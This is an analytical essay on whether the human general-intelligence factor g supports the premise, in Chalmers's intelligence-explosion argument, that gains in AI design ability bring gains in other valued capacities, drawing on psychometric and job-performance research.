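# Human general intelligence (g) as evidence that the capacities of AI systems will rise together

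## The argument and what g is asked to support

People who score above average on one kind of mental test, such as vocabulary, tend to score above average on others, such as arithmetic or repeating strings of digits. General intelligence, usually written g, is the single statistical dimension that best summarises this tendency. The English psychologist Charles Spearman proposed it in 1904.

Several writers have argued that AI systems able to design better AI systems could start a rapid, self-sustaining rise in machine ability, an "intelligence explosion". People mostly hope for or fear the growth of other abilities, such as doing science, persuading people and planning a war, rather than better AI design itself. So the argument needs the premise that those abilities grow along with skill at designing AI. In people, mental abilities do seem to be correlated, which makes g look like evidence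 for the premise. How good that evidence is depends on what exactly the premise requires.

### Good's argument and Chalmers's reconstruction

The statistician I. J. Good gave the basic argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

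The philosopher David Chalmers turned this short passage into numbered premises in *The Singularity* (2010). He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The premises are that there will be AI, that AI will soon lead to AI+, and that AI+ will soon lead to AI++. Each premise carries the proviso "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create further intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a shortage of resources, or a decision not to continue. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, called the article the first comprehensive philosophical analysis of the singularity in a respected philosophy journal.

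Good's reasoning supports the step from AI+ to AI++. If a system is more intelligent than its creator, it can build something more intelligent than its creator could have built, and so more intelligent than itself. Its successor can do the same. If every generation adds at least some fixed amount of intelligence, enough generations will reach AI++. The argument depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers names three ways the thesis might fail. Intelligence might have an upper limit not far above us. Returns might diminish, so that a 10% gain in one generation yields 5% in the next and 2.5% after that. Or intelligence might not correlate well with design skill.

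### The charge of equivocation

The last of these possibilities suggests that "intelligence" may change its meaning over the course of the argument. The loop requires each system to be good at designing AI, but the conclusion, that machines will far surpass human intelligence, is about general competence. If "intelligence" means design ability throughout, the loop may well run, but it produces only a series of ever better AI designers, which might be no good at diplomacy or medicine. If it means general competence throughout, the conclusion is as dramatic as claimed, but each system must produce a successor that is better at everything, and skill at design does not obviously guarantee that. The argument is valid on either reading, but it would be a mistake to defend the loop on the first and draw the conclusion on the second.

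The computer scientist Toby Walsh makes a version of this objection against Chalmers by name in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). He argues that believers in a singularity confuse the intelligence to do a task with the capability to improve that intelligence. His example was deep learning, the training of large neural networks, which had made machines much better at recognising speech and objects. None of that improvement had fed back into deep learning itself; people had made every advance in the algorithms. The example is dated, since AI systems now do part of the work of AI research, but the distinction doesn't depend on it. Roman Yampolskiy's response to Walsh, *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), correctly points out that Chalmers's proof assumes the proportionality thesis, but pointing this out doesn't justify the assumption.

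Walsh's gap is that a system can be good at an ordinary task, such as recognising speech, and useless at improving the systems that do it. There is also a gap in the other direction, since a system could be good at designing AI and still be poor at ordinary tasks, and this is the gap that g might help to bridge. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work on superintelligence, illustrates this second gap. Bostrom's argument implies that an intelligence explosion requires only the abilities involved in augmenting intelligence. Yet his list of "superpowers" for an advanced AI also includes strategising, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity, and these other abilities are most of what makes the list alarming.

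Müller and Cannon (2021) make a related charge about goals rather than abilities. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, they argue that the claim that superintelligent AI would escape human control requires a notion of general intelligence, while the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal requires a notion of instrumental intelligence. If so, the two claims cannot serve as premises of one argument. Their target is the standard case for existential risk, which has different premises from Chalmers's, but they allege the same kind of fault.

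### Replacing intelligence with two capacities

Chalmers's way round the problem is to stop using the word. The argument can run on two "cognitive capacities", G and H, where a cognitive capacity is any specific ability that can be compared between systems. (The capital G is a placeholder. It has nothing to do with the lower-case g of psychology, though the resemblance is unlucky.)

G is a self-amplifying capacity, meaning that when it grows, the ability to create systems that have it grows at least in proportion. The usual candidate is design ability, the ability to design AI systems, which includes programming and research skill. Chalmers's own example is programming. H is any other capacity whose growth would matter to us, which we can call a valued capacity. Chalmers mentions doing science, doing philosophy, creating weapons, taking over the world, bringing about world peace and being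 happy. The argument has two premises.

1. G is self-amplifying, starting from us.
2. G loosely tracks H in the systems that descend from us.

It follows that, absent defeaters, there will be systems whose G and H both far exceed human levels. The argument does not require that there be such a thing as intelligence. The second premise, which is central to this subject, can be called the capacity-correlation premise: growth in a self-amplifying capacity brings growth in other capacities we care about.

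The two premises use different notions of tracking, both of which Chalmers defines. Let G(a) and H(a) be positive numbers measuring how much G and H system a has. G strictly tracks H if, whenever G(a) is greater than G(b), the ratio H(a)/H(b) is at least as large as the ratio G(a)/G(b). If one system has twice as much G as another, it must have at least twice as much H. G loosely tracks H if for every level y of H there is some level x of G such that every system with more than x of G has more than y of H. Doubling G may then add very little to H, but enough G still guarantees any given amount of H.

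To illustrate the difference, suppose that four systems have successively greater design ability, and that three valued capacities each depend on that ability by a different rule.

| Design ability G | H equal to G/20 | H equal to the base-10 logarithm of G | H equal to 10G/(G + 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 2 | 5.00 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 3 | 9.09 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 4 | 9.90 |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 5 | 9.99 |

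Under the rule G/20, a tenfold rise in G brings a tenfold rise in H, so G strictly tracks H. Under the logarithmic rule, the same tenfold rise takes H only from 2 to 3, so strict tracking fails. Loose tracking still holds because H can reach any level if G is high enough. For example, a G above one million guarantees an H above 6. Under the rule in the last column, both strict and loose tracking fail. H keeps rising but never reaches 10, so no amount of design ability guarantees a level of 11. Persuasion might be like this, if there is a limit to what the best possible argument can get a person to do.

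### Which premise needs which kind of tracking

Premise 1 requires strict tracking. G′ is the ability to create systems with G, measured as the highest level of G that a given system can build into another. Chalmers calls G self-amplifying, relative to us, if we can build something with more G than we have and G strictly tracks G′ from there on.

Suppose that human design ability is 100 and that humans can build a system with 110. That system has 1.1 times our G. Under strict tracking, it also has at least 1.1 times our ability to create G, so it can build a system with at least 1.1 × 110 = 121. That system can build one with at least 133.1, and each later generation is also at least 10% above the last. The forty-ninth system passes 10,000, a hundred times the human level. Now suppose that the system at 110 can build only up to 115. Strict tracking then fails, because 115/110 is about 1.05,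 which is less than 1.1. If the gains shrank in Chalmers's pattern of diminishing returns (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on), design ability would level off at about 121.

Loose tracking would not be enough to keep the loop going. It would guarantee that systems with enormous G can build systems with enormous G, but the loop could still stall at 110, before producing any such system.

Such strict tracking is a strong requirement, and some skills probably don't meet it. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, which responds to 26 commentaries on the article, Chalmers relates a parody from a teacher in an audience at Berkeley. In the parody, a superteacher is someone we teach to surpass all existing teachers. Because teaching teachers is a teaching activity, a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers doubts that a teacher who is 10% better can produce pupils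 who are 10% better at teaching, even in ordinary cases, and he suspects that the limits of the brain would bring diminishing returns. Someone who accepts Good's argument has to explain why designing AI is different. Chalmers thinks it may be, but he also says that the prospects for a full-blown singularity may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and he is mildly disappointed that none of the commentators focused on it.

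The philosopher David Thorstad has since focused his criticism on growth. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he reads Good as assuming one unambiguous concept of general intelligence that applies to machines. He grants the assumption for the sake of argument and notes that Chalmers may not need it. His objection is that good ideas become harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, for example, chip makers kept up Moore's law, the regular doubling of hardware capacity, by using vastly more labour and capital while the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold. If AI research goes the same way, premise 1 is doubtful whether or not premise 2 is true.

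Premise 2 needs only the loose kind, because systems don't need H, such as skill at science or strategy, to build their successors. If they do need those skills, the skills already count as part of design ability. H only has to rise with design ability eventually, so premise 2 is much easier to satisfy than premise 1. Showing that some valued capacity lags behind design ability does not by itself refute premise 2.

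Loose tracking can also hold while H grows too slowly to matter. Under the logarithmic rule, with design ability (G) rising 10% per generation from 100, H takes 49 generations to go from 2 to 4. It takes nearly 4,800 to reach 200, a hundred times its starting value, and by then G is a 1 followed by 200 zeros. Physical limits would presumably end the process long before that. Chalmers allows for this by noting that G need only amplify itself until H is far above human levels. In practice, then, the premise has to mean that valued capacities reach important levels within the range that design ability actually covers. This requires more than loose tracking but less than strict tracking, and it is the version worth collecting evidence for.

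Some recent writing assumes such a connection and examines its consequences. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) starts from AI that can accelerate research, which could compress a century of technological progress into a few years. It expects challenges including new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled autocracies and races to grab resources in space, along with chances to improve quality of life and collective decision-making. This requires research skill to carry over into weapons technology and political control, which count as valued capacities here because they matter, whether or not they are good.

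### What Chalmers says about g

Chalmers introduces g as a possible reason to do without G and H. The article reports that many intelligence researchers believe there is a general intelligence, often labelled g, that lies at the core of cognitive ability and correlates with many different cognitive capacities. If they are right, and the same holds for machines, the original argument could keep the word "intelligence".

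Others disagree, and Chalmers describes three levels of doubt. The first is that there may be no single thing that deserves the name, only many ways of evaluating a thinker. (A footnote cites the statistician Cosma Shalizi, who argues that g is a statistical artefact.) The second is that there may be a single thing in humans, but one we cannot extend to arbitrary non-human systems. The third is that we may be able to extend it, but its correlations with other capacities may hold only in humans. This last doubt most weakens any inference from g to machines, because it could be right even if everything psychologists have found about people is true.

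The philosopher Daniel Dennett makes a different complaint, that any measure of intelligence humans devise will be too human-centred to be fair to other minds. Chalmers replies that a human-centred measure will at least capture something humans care about, so an explosion in it would still matter enormously. That seems right, and it means we can choose an H as human-centred as we like, but it doesn't show that H will rise when G does.

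Chalmers reformulates the argument so that it does not rest on g, and calls the extent to which cognitive capacities correlate with each other "a substantive open question". He lists a lack of correlation among the possible obstacles to a singularity. Structural obstacles would stop capacities from amplifying themselves, correlation obstacles would leave the amplified capacity unconnected to anything interesting, and manifestation obstacles would keep systems from using the capacities they have. With a correlation obstacle, for example, an increase in programming ability might bring no increase in the ability to solve scientific or social problems, wage war or make peace. Chalmers finds the link more plausible for doing science than for being happy, and expects intelligence to correlate more with calculation than with wisdom. He suspects that enough capacities will correlate to make any intelligence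 explosion an interesting one, and considers manifestation obstacles the more serious threat.

Evidence could help us assess that suspicion. Humans are the only general-purpose thinkers researchers have tested in the thousands, measuring different abilities and comparing them with each other for over a century. If the human findings support premise 2, they do so through g.

### Correlation, factors and variance explained

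A correlation measures how far two sets of scores rise and fall together across a group. To compute it, each person's score on each test is converted into a distance from the group's average, in standard deviations (a measure of how spread out the scores are). The correlation, r, is the average over the group of the product of each person's two converted scores, and it lies between −1 and 1. At r = 1, each person's converted scores on the two tests are equal, and at r = 0 the scores have no linear relation. At r = 0.5, the best linear prediction for a person two standard deviations above average on one test is one standard deviation above average on the other. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in scores on one test that the other predicts. Here that share is 25%, so many people can still be good at one and poor at the other.

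These correlations do not depend on average scores, so none would change if everybody in the group gained ten points on the vocabulary test. A correlation describes differences among the members of a population, whether of people, animals or AI models, and it may differ in another population.

Spearman's 1904 data covered six measures of school performance: classics, French, English, mathematics, music and telling musical pitches apart. Every pair correlated positively, from 0.40 for pitch and music to 0.83 for classics and French. A table of correlations with no negative entries is called a positive manifold, and mental tests have repeatedly produced one since.

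Factor analysis is a way to account for such a table with a small number of unobserved variables, called factors. In the simplest model, which has one factor, a person's score on a test is their standing on that factor multiplied by a number called the test's loading, plus a remainder specific to the test. With scores converted as above, the loading equals the correlation between the test and the factor. If the model is right and the remainders are unrelated to each other, the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings. In Spearman's data, classics has a loading of 0.958 and French 0.882, which gives a predicted correlation of 0.84, and the observed correlation is 0.83. For mathematics and pitch, the predicted correlation is 0.50 and the observed one is 0.45, so the fit is good but not perfect.

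A test's squared loading is the share of its variance (the square of its standard deviation) that the factor accounts for. The average of the squared loadings, called the variance explained, is the share for the whole set of tests. For Spearman's six measures it is about 63%. This is a share of the differences between people. It can't be the share of a person's ability that consists of g, since g is defined only as a standing relative to others.

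Many studies use a slightly different tool, the principal component. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the test scores that varies as much as possible from person to person, given a fixed total for the squared weights. It has a simple formula when k tests all correlate with each other at the same r. By symmetry each test gets the same weight. The plain sum of k converted scores has a variance of k, one unit from each test, plus k(k − 1)r from the pairs. Scaling the weights so that their squares add up to one divides this by k and leaves 1 + (k − 1)r. The total variance of all the tests is k. The first component therefore explains

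(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

of the variance. For five tests at r = 0.5 this is (1 + 4 × 0.5)/5 = 3/5, or 60%.

A common factor fitted to the same five tests explains less of the variance. Each loading has to be the square root of 0.5, about 0.71, for the product of any two to equal the correlation of 0.5, so the factor explains 50%. A principal component explains more because it summarises everything in the scores, including measurement error and what is peculiar to each test, while a common factor accounts only for what the tests share. The gap can be wide when there are few tests. With five uncorrelated tests, the first component still explains 20% of the variance and a common factor explains none. With twenty tests at r = 0.5, the component explains 52.5%, close to the factor's 50%. A figure for variance explained therefore means little unless the number of tests and the method are also given.

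The two tools also differ in what they assume. A principal component compresses the test scores without assuming anything about what produced them, whereas a common factor is part of a model in which an unobserved variable makes the scores correlate. A good fit shows that the correlations are consistent with such a variable, but other causes can produce the same correlations.

### The steps from g to the premise

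None of these statistics has the same logical form as a tracking claim. Strict tracking compares ratios, but ordinary test scores have no true zero, so it isn't clear what it would mean for one person to have 10% more g than another. The data on g therefore can't establish premise 1. Premise 2 needs loose tracking, which is a claim about every system above some threshold, whereas a correlation is a tendency with exceptions. A positive correlation in some group doesn't rule out a failure of loose tracking at higher levels, and two capacities that are unrelated in the measured range could still rise together beyond it. So g could at most be evidence for the capacity-correlation premise, and the inference from g to that premise takes five steps.

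1. Mental tests correlate positively across people. This is the positive manifold itself.

2. Design ability and the valued capacities share in the pattern. Standard test batteries contain vocabulary questions and puzzles with blocks. They do not contain AI research, military strategy or wisdom, and the correlations among the tests say nothing about those until somebody measures them.

3. The link holds when somebody raises an ability deliberately. People in a test sample differ for all sorts of reasons, many of which affect several abilities at once. Developers who train a system to write better code are pushing on one ability, and the others may or may not follow. Taller children have bigger feet, but larger shoes make nobody taller.

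4. The link holds above the human range. Every score behind g comes from a human being, and premise 2 is about systems with far more design ability than any human has.

5. The link holds in other kinds of mind. Whatever makes abilities go together in people, whether brains, genes, schooling or something else, an AI system might lack it. Chalmers's premise can make do with less than a link across all possible minds, since it is enough for the correlation to hold within some type of system that we could build, or for design ability to go with the capacity to create systems that have H. Even so, a sample made up entirely of humans contains no system of the type in question.

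## How closely design ability and other valued capacities correlate in people

Psychologists have over a century of data on the first of these steps, the positive correlations among mental tests. They have much less on the second, because few have tested people's skill at designing AI systems, planning a war or making peace. But they have measured how well g predicts some of the closest substitutes for these skills, such as learning to program, doing a job well and leading a group.

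### The positive manifold

The pattern Spearman found in 1904 has held up well since. His figures came from a few dozen schoolchildren, so on their own they could have reflected a quirk of one school. In 1993 the American psychologist John Carroll published a reanalysis of more than 460 sets of test data, in which he arranged abilities in three layers. The bottom layer contains many narrow skills, such as memory span. The middle layer contains a few broad abilities, such as reasoning, visual perception and mental speed. Carroll put g at the top because people who do well on one broad ability tend to do well on the others.

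The encyclopedia article *g factor (psychometrics)* reproduces the correlations among the eleven subtests of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a widely used battery of tests. The subtests' loadings on g range from 0.48, for a speed test of matching symbols to digits, to 0.83, for vocabulary. g explains 48% of the variance in the subtest scores, calculated by averaging the squared loadings. In broad batteries, it usually explains between 40% and 50%.

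Even within a single test battery, g explains only part of how strongly particular abilities correlate. Every pair of Wechsler subtests correlates positively, but some pairs do so much more than others. Digit span (repeating strings of digits) and object assembly (a kind of jigsaw) each have a g loading of 0.56, so if g were all they shared, they would correlate at 0.31. They correlate at only 0.14. Object assembly and block design, in which people copy patterns with coloured blocks, correlate at 0.58, though g alone would produce a correlation of 0.39. Both involve fitting shapes together, and people who are good at that have an advantage on both tests whatever their g.

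Different test batteries usually yield nearly the same g, although Carroll conceded that the tests in a data set influence its general factor. Wendy Johnson and colleagues extracted g separately from three batteries that the same group of adults had taken, and reported in 2004 that the three versions correlated almost perfectly. *Still just 1 g* (2008) describes a replication with 500 Dutch seamen and five batteries. This was a harder test because the batteries included many measures of perception and dexterity and few of verbal ability, and the seamen had a somewhat narrow range of ability. Almost all the correlations between versions of g were at least 0.95. The exceptions all involved the Cattell Culture Fair Test, which consists of four very similar puzzle tasks, and the lowest was 0.77.

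So any sufficiently varied battery of tests seems to rank people on nearly the same g. This result doesn't settle why the tests correlate, which psychologists still dispute, and it isn't evidence about abilities that no battery measures.

### What the batteries leave out

Those missing abilities include most of the ones that matter here, because of how psychologists build tests. For purposes of measurement, *Defining intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024) defines human intelligence as a person's maximal capacity to complete a new, standardised task with verifiably correct answers. This sensibly describes what intelligence tests measure, but designing AI systems fits it badly.

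Intelligence tests are meant to use tasks the test-taker has never practised, but AI researchers have practised their work for years. Gignac and Szodorai insist on this difference and count practised skill as achievement or expertise rather than intelligence. Tests also measure what people can do when they try their hardest for an hour or two, while a research career depends at least as much on what they do on an ordinary day. Overall intelligence correlates only moderately, at about 0.45, with how much people typically engage in intellectual activity. Finally, a tester needs an answer key, which exists for arithmetic but not for whether a peace proposal is fair or whether a promising line of research deserves five more years.

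The tests reasonably leave these things out, because doing so makes them more reliable. But the near-perfect agreement between batteries therefore covers only a restricted class of tasks. Finding out whether design ability correlates with performance on those tasks requires measuring it.

### Programming

Programming is Chalmers's example of a self-amplifying capacity, and the part of AI design that psychologists have studied most. The highest correlations come from a small experiment reported in *Relating Natural Language Aptitude to Individual Differences in Learning Programming Languages* (Prat, Madhyastha and colleagues, 2020). The researchers recruited 42 young adults who had never programmed, and analysed results for 36 of them. Participants first took tests of reasoning, memory, arithmetic and language aptitude, then worked through an online Python course in ten 45-minute sessions.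 The researchers recorded how fast each person moved through the lessons, gave a 50-question test on the material, and had three raters mark a rock-paper-scissors program that each person wrote.

The best predictor overall was Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, an abstract pattern-completion test that psychologists often use as a stand-in for g. It correlated at 0.66 with speed of learning, 0.71 with the quality of the program and 0.55 with knowledge of Python. These correlations are very high for a single test, but the sample was only 36 people, and the 95% confidence interval around 0.71 runs from about 0.50 to 0.84. The experiment also gave everyone the same lessons and time, which removes many of the differences among real programmers, such as interest and years of practice.

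Larger collections of data give lower figures. Timo Gnambs pooled 19 studies of objectively measured programming ability, published between 1974 and 2014 and covering 1,695 people. Jarrett (2015) summarizes that work in *The surprising truth about which personality traits do and don't correlate*. Intelligence was the strongest correlate, but intelligence and personality together accounted for only about 12% of the differences in programming ability. The correlation with intelligence alone therefore can't have been higher than about 0.35, the square root of 0.12.

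Some of the gap between 0.35 and 0.71 may come from poor measurement of programming skill. *The cognition of programming* (2023) reports on 282 Australian undergraduates who took five cognitive tests at the start of a twelve-week programming course and a general programming test at the end. The programming test had two versions, with reliabilities (the share of variance in scores that doesn't come from measurement error) of 0.29 and 0.55. A test's correlation with any other measure can't exceed the square root of its reliability, so even a perfect predictor of programming skill would have correlated at no more than 0.54 with the first version and 0.74 with the second.

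Despite this, a factor combining algebra, logical reasoning and pattern recognition predicted both the programming test and course grades, with standardised coefficients of 0.49 and 0.54. (A standardised coefficient is the predicted change in the outcome, in standard deviations, when one predictor rises by one standard deviation and the others stay fixed.) A second factor, for learning vocabulary and grammar, added almost nothing to the prediction. Prat and colleagues had found the reverse, that language aptitude mattered a good deal and numeracy very little once they took the other predictors into account. The two results may conflict less than they appear to, because the two factors in *The cognition of programming* correlated at about 0.74, and when predictors overlap that much, small differences between samples can determine which one appears to matter. One would expect such an overlap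 if g contributed to both factors.

General ability still predicts programming performance much less well than data on how students actually program. Watson's *An Exploration of Traditional and Data Driven Predictors of Programming Performance* combined 482 results on 116 possible predictors from fifty years of research, and the strongest predictors used such data. For example, a score based on how quickly students fixed different kinds of error relative to their classmates explained between 42% and 44% of the variance in performance in three separate groups.

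There is less evidence on professionals. Duvall (1981), in *Predictive Validation of a Computer Programmer Selection Test*, compared the aptitude scores of 32 programmers at a tax-processing company with their supervisors' ratings and found no significant relationship. This is only weak evidence that there is no link. With 32 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.35 to be significant, so a study this size would usually miss a true correlation of 0.3. The other studies are limited too, because they tested beginners. Writing a rock-paper-scissors game after seven and a half hours of lessons is very different from finding a better way to train a neural network, and how well intelligence predicts the second is still largely a guess.

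### Job performance and range restriction

Psychologists have far more data on job performance in general. In 1998, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter put the correlation between general mental ability and job performance at 0.51, in a summary that has since been cited thousands of times. That figure made ability tests look like one of the best ways to choose employees. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lowered the estimate to 0.31. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reported a still lower average of 0.23, which another team had found by pooling 113 studies from this century.

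All of these numbers are adjusted correlations. The raw average in the 113 studies was 0.16, and researchers adjust such figures upwards for two reasons. The first is that supervisors' ratings are unreliable, which lowers correlations just as an unreliable programming test does. Hardly anyone objects to this correction. The second is range restriction, and researchers disagree sharply about correcting for it.

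Suppose a firm tests all its applicants and hires the half with the highest scores. Scores vary much less among the people it hires than among all the applicants. If the applicants' scores are normally distributed, the standard deviation among those hired is only 0.60 of the applicants'. Test scores will therefore correlate less with performance among the employees than they would have among all the applicants, and a researcher who studies only employees will underestimate how useful the test is. If the researcher knows both standard deviations, they can use a formula to recover the correlation among applicants.

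Usually the researcher knows the standard deviation of test scores only for employees, not for applicants. About 80% of the studies behind these averages are "concurrent", meaning that they tested people who already had the job. Earlier reviewers worked out a correction from the minority of studies that did have applicant data and applied it to all of them. Sackett and colleagues argue that this is a mistake. The firms in concurrent studies had hired people on some other basis, such as an interview, which narrows the range of test scores only to the extent that interview results and test scores correlate. The highest correlation Sackett and colleagues could find between different hiring methods was about 0.50. At that level, the standard deviation of test scores stays at 0.90 or more of its original value unless a firm hires a tenth of its applicants or fewer. The right correction is then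 small, and without good information they prefer to make none.

*Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* (Oh, Le and Roth, 2023) and *To correct or not to correct for range restriction* (Oh, Mendoza and Le, 2023) replied that this goes too far. The second reply cites evidence that the standard deviation of cognitive test scores among employees averages around 0.70 of the applicants', compared with about 0.90 for personality tests. It also cites older reviews in which concurrent studies and studies of applicants gave roughly equal raw correlations, which would be odd if restriction were severe in one kind of study and slight in the other. Not knowing how much restriction there was is no reason to assume there was none. Oh, Mendoza and Le would estimate the applicants' standard deviation from national norms for job applicants, adjusted downwards because people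 who apply for a particular job differ less than applicants in general.

Under the standard formula for direct selection on the test, a correlation of 0.30 among employees becomes 0.33 if their standard deviation is 0.90 of the applicants', and 0.41 if it is 0.70. Sackett and colleagues accept that restriction can be large in a concurrent study, but only if the firm originally hired very selectively and used something that correlated above 0.70 with the test. They find it implausible that the average study was like that. Their critics seem right that the evidence doesn't justify a blanket rule against correction. But this can't easily justify a return to the old figure of 0.51, because the figure of 0.23 for this century already includes a correction for restricted range. *GATB Validities*, a chapter by an American national committee that reanalysed the studies Hunter had used, records an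 earlier round of the same argument.

Corrections of this kind matter to the premise that capacities correlate. Programmers and scientists have passed through years of exams and interviews, so raw correlations among them probably understate the link in the general population. But even the highest estimate gives the premise only limited support. A correlation of 0.51 leaves 74% of the variance in job performance unexplained, and one of 0.23 leaves about 95%.

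Correlations also vary around these averages in ways that matter for technical work. Sackett and colleagues give a standard deviation of 0.14 around their average of 0.31, so a correlation of 0.15 or 0.45 in a particular setting would not be unusual. They expect ability to matter more when people are trying their hardest at a defined task, as when a soldier repairs a broken radio in front of an examiner, than in everyday work, where effort matters more. They also note that ability has long been a very strong predictor of success in training, though nobody had yet recalculated those figures with the new approach to range restriction. The link with training might explain why the correlations were so high among Prat's beginners, since learning something unfamiliar under instruction is similar to what people do in an intelligence test.

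### From science to happiness

Chalmers's list of valued capacities includes the ability to take over the world, which no test measures. For some of the others, or for similar capacities, psychologists have pooled enough studies to estimate a correlation.

Some evidence on scientific work comes from the Graduate Record Examinations, an entrance test for American graduate schools whose verbal and quantitative parts are fair proxies for g. In 2001 Nathan Kuncel, Sarah Hezlett and Deniz Ones pooled the studies of how well it predicts later success. Scores predicted grades and professors' opinions moderately well, but their correlation with how much research the students went on to produce was only about 0.1, even after correction for restricted range. Publication counts are a crude measure of scientific ability, however, and graduate students are already a selected group. Studies that follow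 the most able people for decades are better evidence on how much differences in ability still matter among them.

The correlations for creativity are similar. In 2021 Maciej Karwowski and colleagues combined 30 studies of creative achievement, such as inventions, publications and works of art, and found a correlation of 0.16 with intelligence. For leadership, Timothy Judge, Amy Colbert and Remus Ilies pooled 151 samples in 2004 and found a correlation of 0.21, or 0.27 after correcting for range restriction. Leadership is the closest the research comes to Chalmers's more political examples, such as taking over the world. Leading a committee is a weak proxy for that, but both require getting other people to do things.

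In a 2007 study of 1,484 university students by Keith Stanovich and Richard West, intelligence did very little to stop people from favouring their own side. The students judged factual claims that some of them would rather not believe, such as smokers judging claims about smoking. Smokers and non-smokers disagreed in the expected direction, as did other opposed groups, and the disagreement was about as large among students with high cognitive ability as among the rest. If the same were true of AI systems, a better designer wouldn't necessarily be a fairer judge of evidence about its own designs.

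The correlation between IQ and happiness depends on whether individuals or nations are compared. In 2012 Ruut Veenhoven and Yowon Choi reviewed 23 studies of individuals and found no correlation, but when they compared the averages of 143 nations, they found a strong positive one. Both results can be true, since richer countries have better schools and happier citizens, and this need not make the more intelligent people within a country happier. Chalmers suggests that design ability might still correlate with the capacity to create happy systems, but human test data are little help in testing this, since people don't design minds.

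Wisdom is harder to measure. Some researchers ask people to talk through a difficult life problem and have judges score the answers, while others use questionnaires that ask people to describe themselves. Scores from the two methods don't match well, so a single pooled correlation between wisdom and intelligence would mean little.

| Capacity | Measure and source | Sample | Correlation with intelligence | Corrected for |
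|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to program | Speed, program quality and knowledge of Python (Prat and colleagues) | 36 people | 0.55 to 0.71 | Nothing |
| Programming | Objective tests of skill (Gnambs, as summarised by Jarrett) | 1,695 people in 19 studies | At most about 0.35 | None stated |
| Job performance | Overall performance, older studies (Sackett and colleagues) | Studies at least 50 years old | 0.31 | Unreliable ratings |
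| Job performance | Overall performance, this century (Sackett and colleagues) | 113 studies | 0.23 | Unreliable ratings and restricted range |
| Scientific work | Research output after graduate entrance test (Kuncel and colleagues) | Graduate students, pooled studies | About 0.1 | Restricted range |
| Creativity | Creative achievement (Karwowski and colleagues) | 30 studies | 0.16 | Nothing |
| Leadership | Effectiveness and emergence as a leader (Judge and colleagues) | 151 samples | 0.21 or 0.27 | Unreliable measures; the higher figure also for restricted range |
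| Resistance to one-sided reasoning | Judging claims that favour one's own group (Stanovich and West) | 1,484 students | Close to 0 | Nothing |
| Happiness | Reported happiness (Veenhoven and Choi) | 23 studies | About 0 | Nothing |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the measures differ in quality and in the corrections applied. Still, the correlations tend to be smaller for capacities that are less like a test. They are highest for learning a new skill with right and wrong answers, lower for achievements that take years and depend on other people, and roughly zero for happiness and fair-mindedness. None of the pooled results is clearly negative, so there doesn't seem to be a trade-off between intelligence and these other capacities. But a positive sign alone is a much weaker result than the one from the Wechsler subtests.

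### Two correlates of g can be nearly unrelated

Every correlation in this table is between a capacity and intelligence, but premise 2 is about the link between one capacity and another, which can be very different. If design ability and persuasion each correlate with g at 0.4 and share nothing else, then by the product rule for a single factor they correlate with each other at 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

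That connection is very weak. Design ability would account for 2.6% of the variance in persuasion. If the scores are normally distributed, a person in the top half for design has about a 55% chance of also being in the top half for persuasion, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. Somebody two standard deviations above average at design, roughly the top 2%, would on average be only a third of a standard deviation above average at persuasion.

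The products of the figures in the table are even smaller. If intelligence correlates with programming at 0.35 and with leadership at 0.27, it alone would make programming and leadership correlate at 0.09. For programming and creative achievement, the product is 0.06. For two capacities to correlate at 0.5 through g alone, each would have to correlate with g at about 0.71. That matches the highest figure from Prat's experiment, but every other figure in the table is well below it.

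The products may be inaccurate for two reasons. First, noise in the measures lowers the measured correlations. If the measures of design and persuasion each have a reliability of 0.6, and the measure of g is perfect, a measured correlation of 0.4 with g corresponds to a true correlation of about 0.52, and the product rises from 0.16 to 0.27. Second, two capacities may share something besides g, as block design and object assembly do. Programming and mathematics, for example, both reward patience with formal rules. Two capacities might also work against each other, if years spent on one leave less time for the other. If both capacities correlate 0.4 with g, their correlation with each other could in principle be anything from −0.68 to 1.

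So a capacity's correlation with g is poor evidence about its correlation with design ability, unless the capacity and design ability both correlate highly with g. This doesn't refute premise 2, which requires only that valued capacities loosely track design ability, but it removes much of the support that g seemed to offer. Measuring design ability and a valued capacity in the same people would be a more direct test.

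### Measuring both in the same people

Few studies do this, and those that come close mostly compare programming with other academic skills. In Prat's experiment, the quality of people's Python programs correlated at 0.54 both with their aptitude for learning foreign languages and with their numeracy, well above 0.16. If languages and mathematics count as valued capacities, this is direct evidence for the premise, though it comes from the same 36 beginners.

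*Exploring Latent Profiles of Metacognition and Their Impact on Computational Thinking*, a study of high-school students, reports lower correlations for a related pair of capacities. Students' scores for computational thinking (approaching problems as a programmer would) correlated at 0.20 to 0.40 with their skill at mathematical modelling (using mathematics to describe real situations). However, the computational thinking scores measured a disposition to think this way, which a student can have without being able to write a program.

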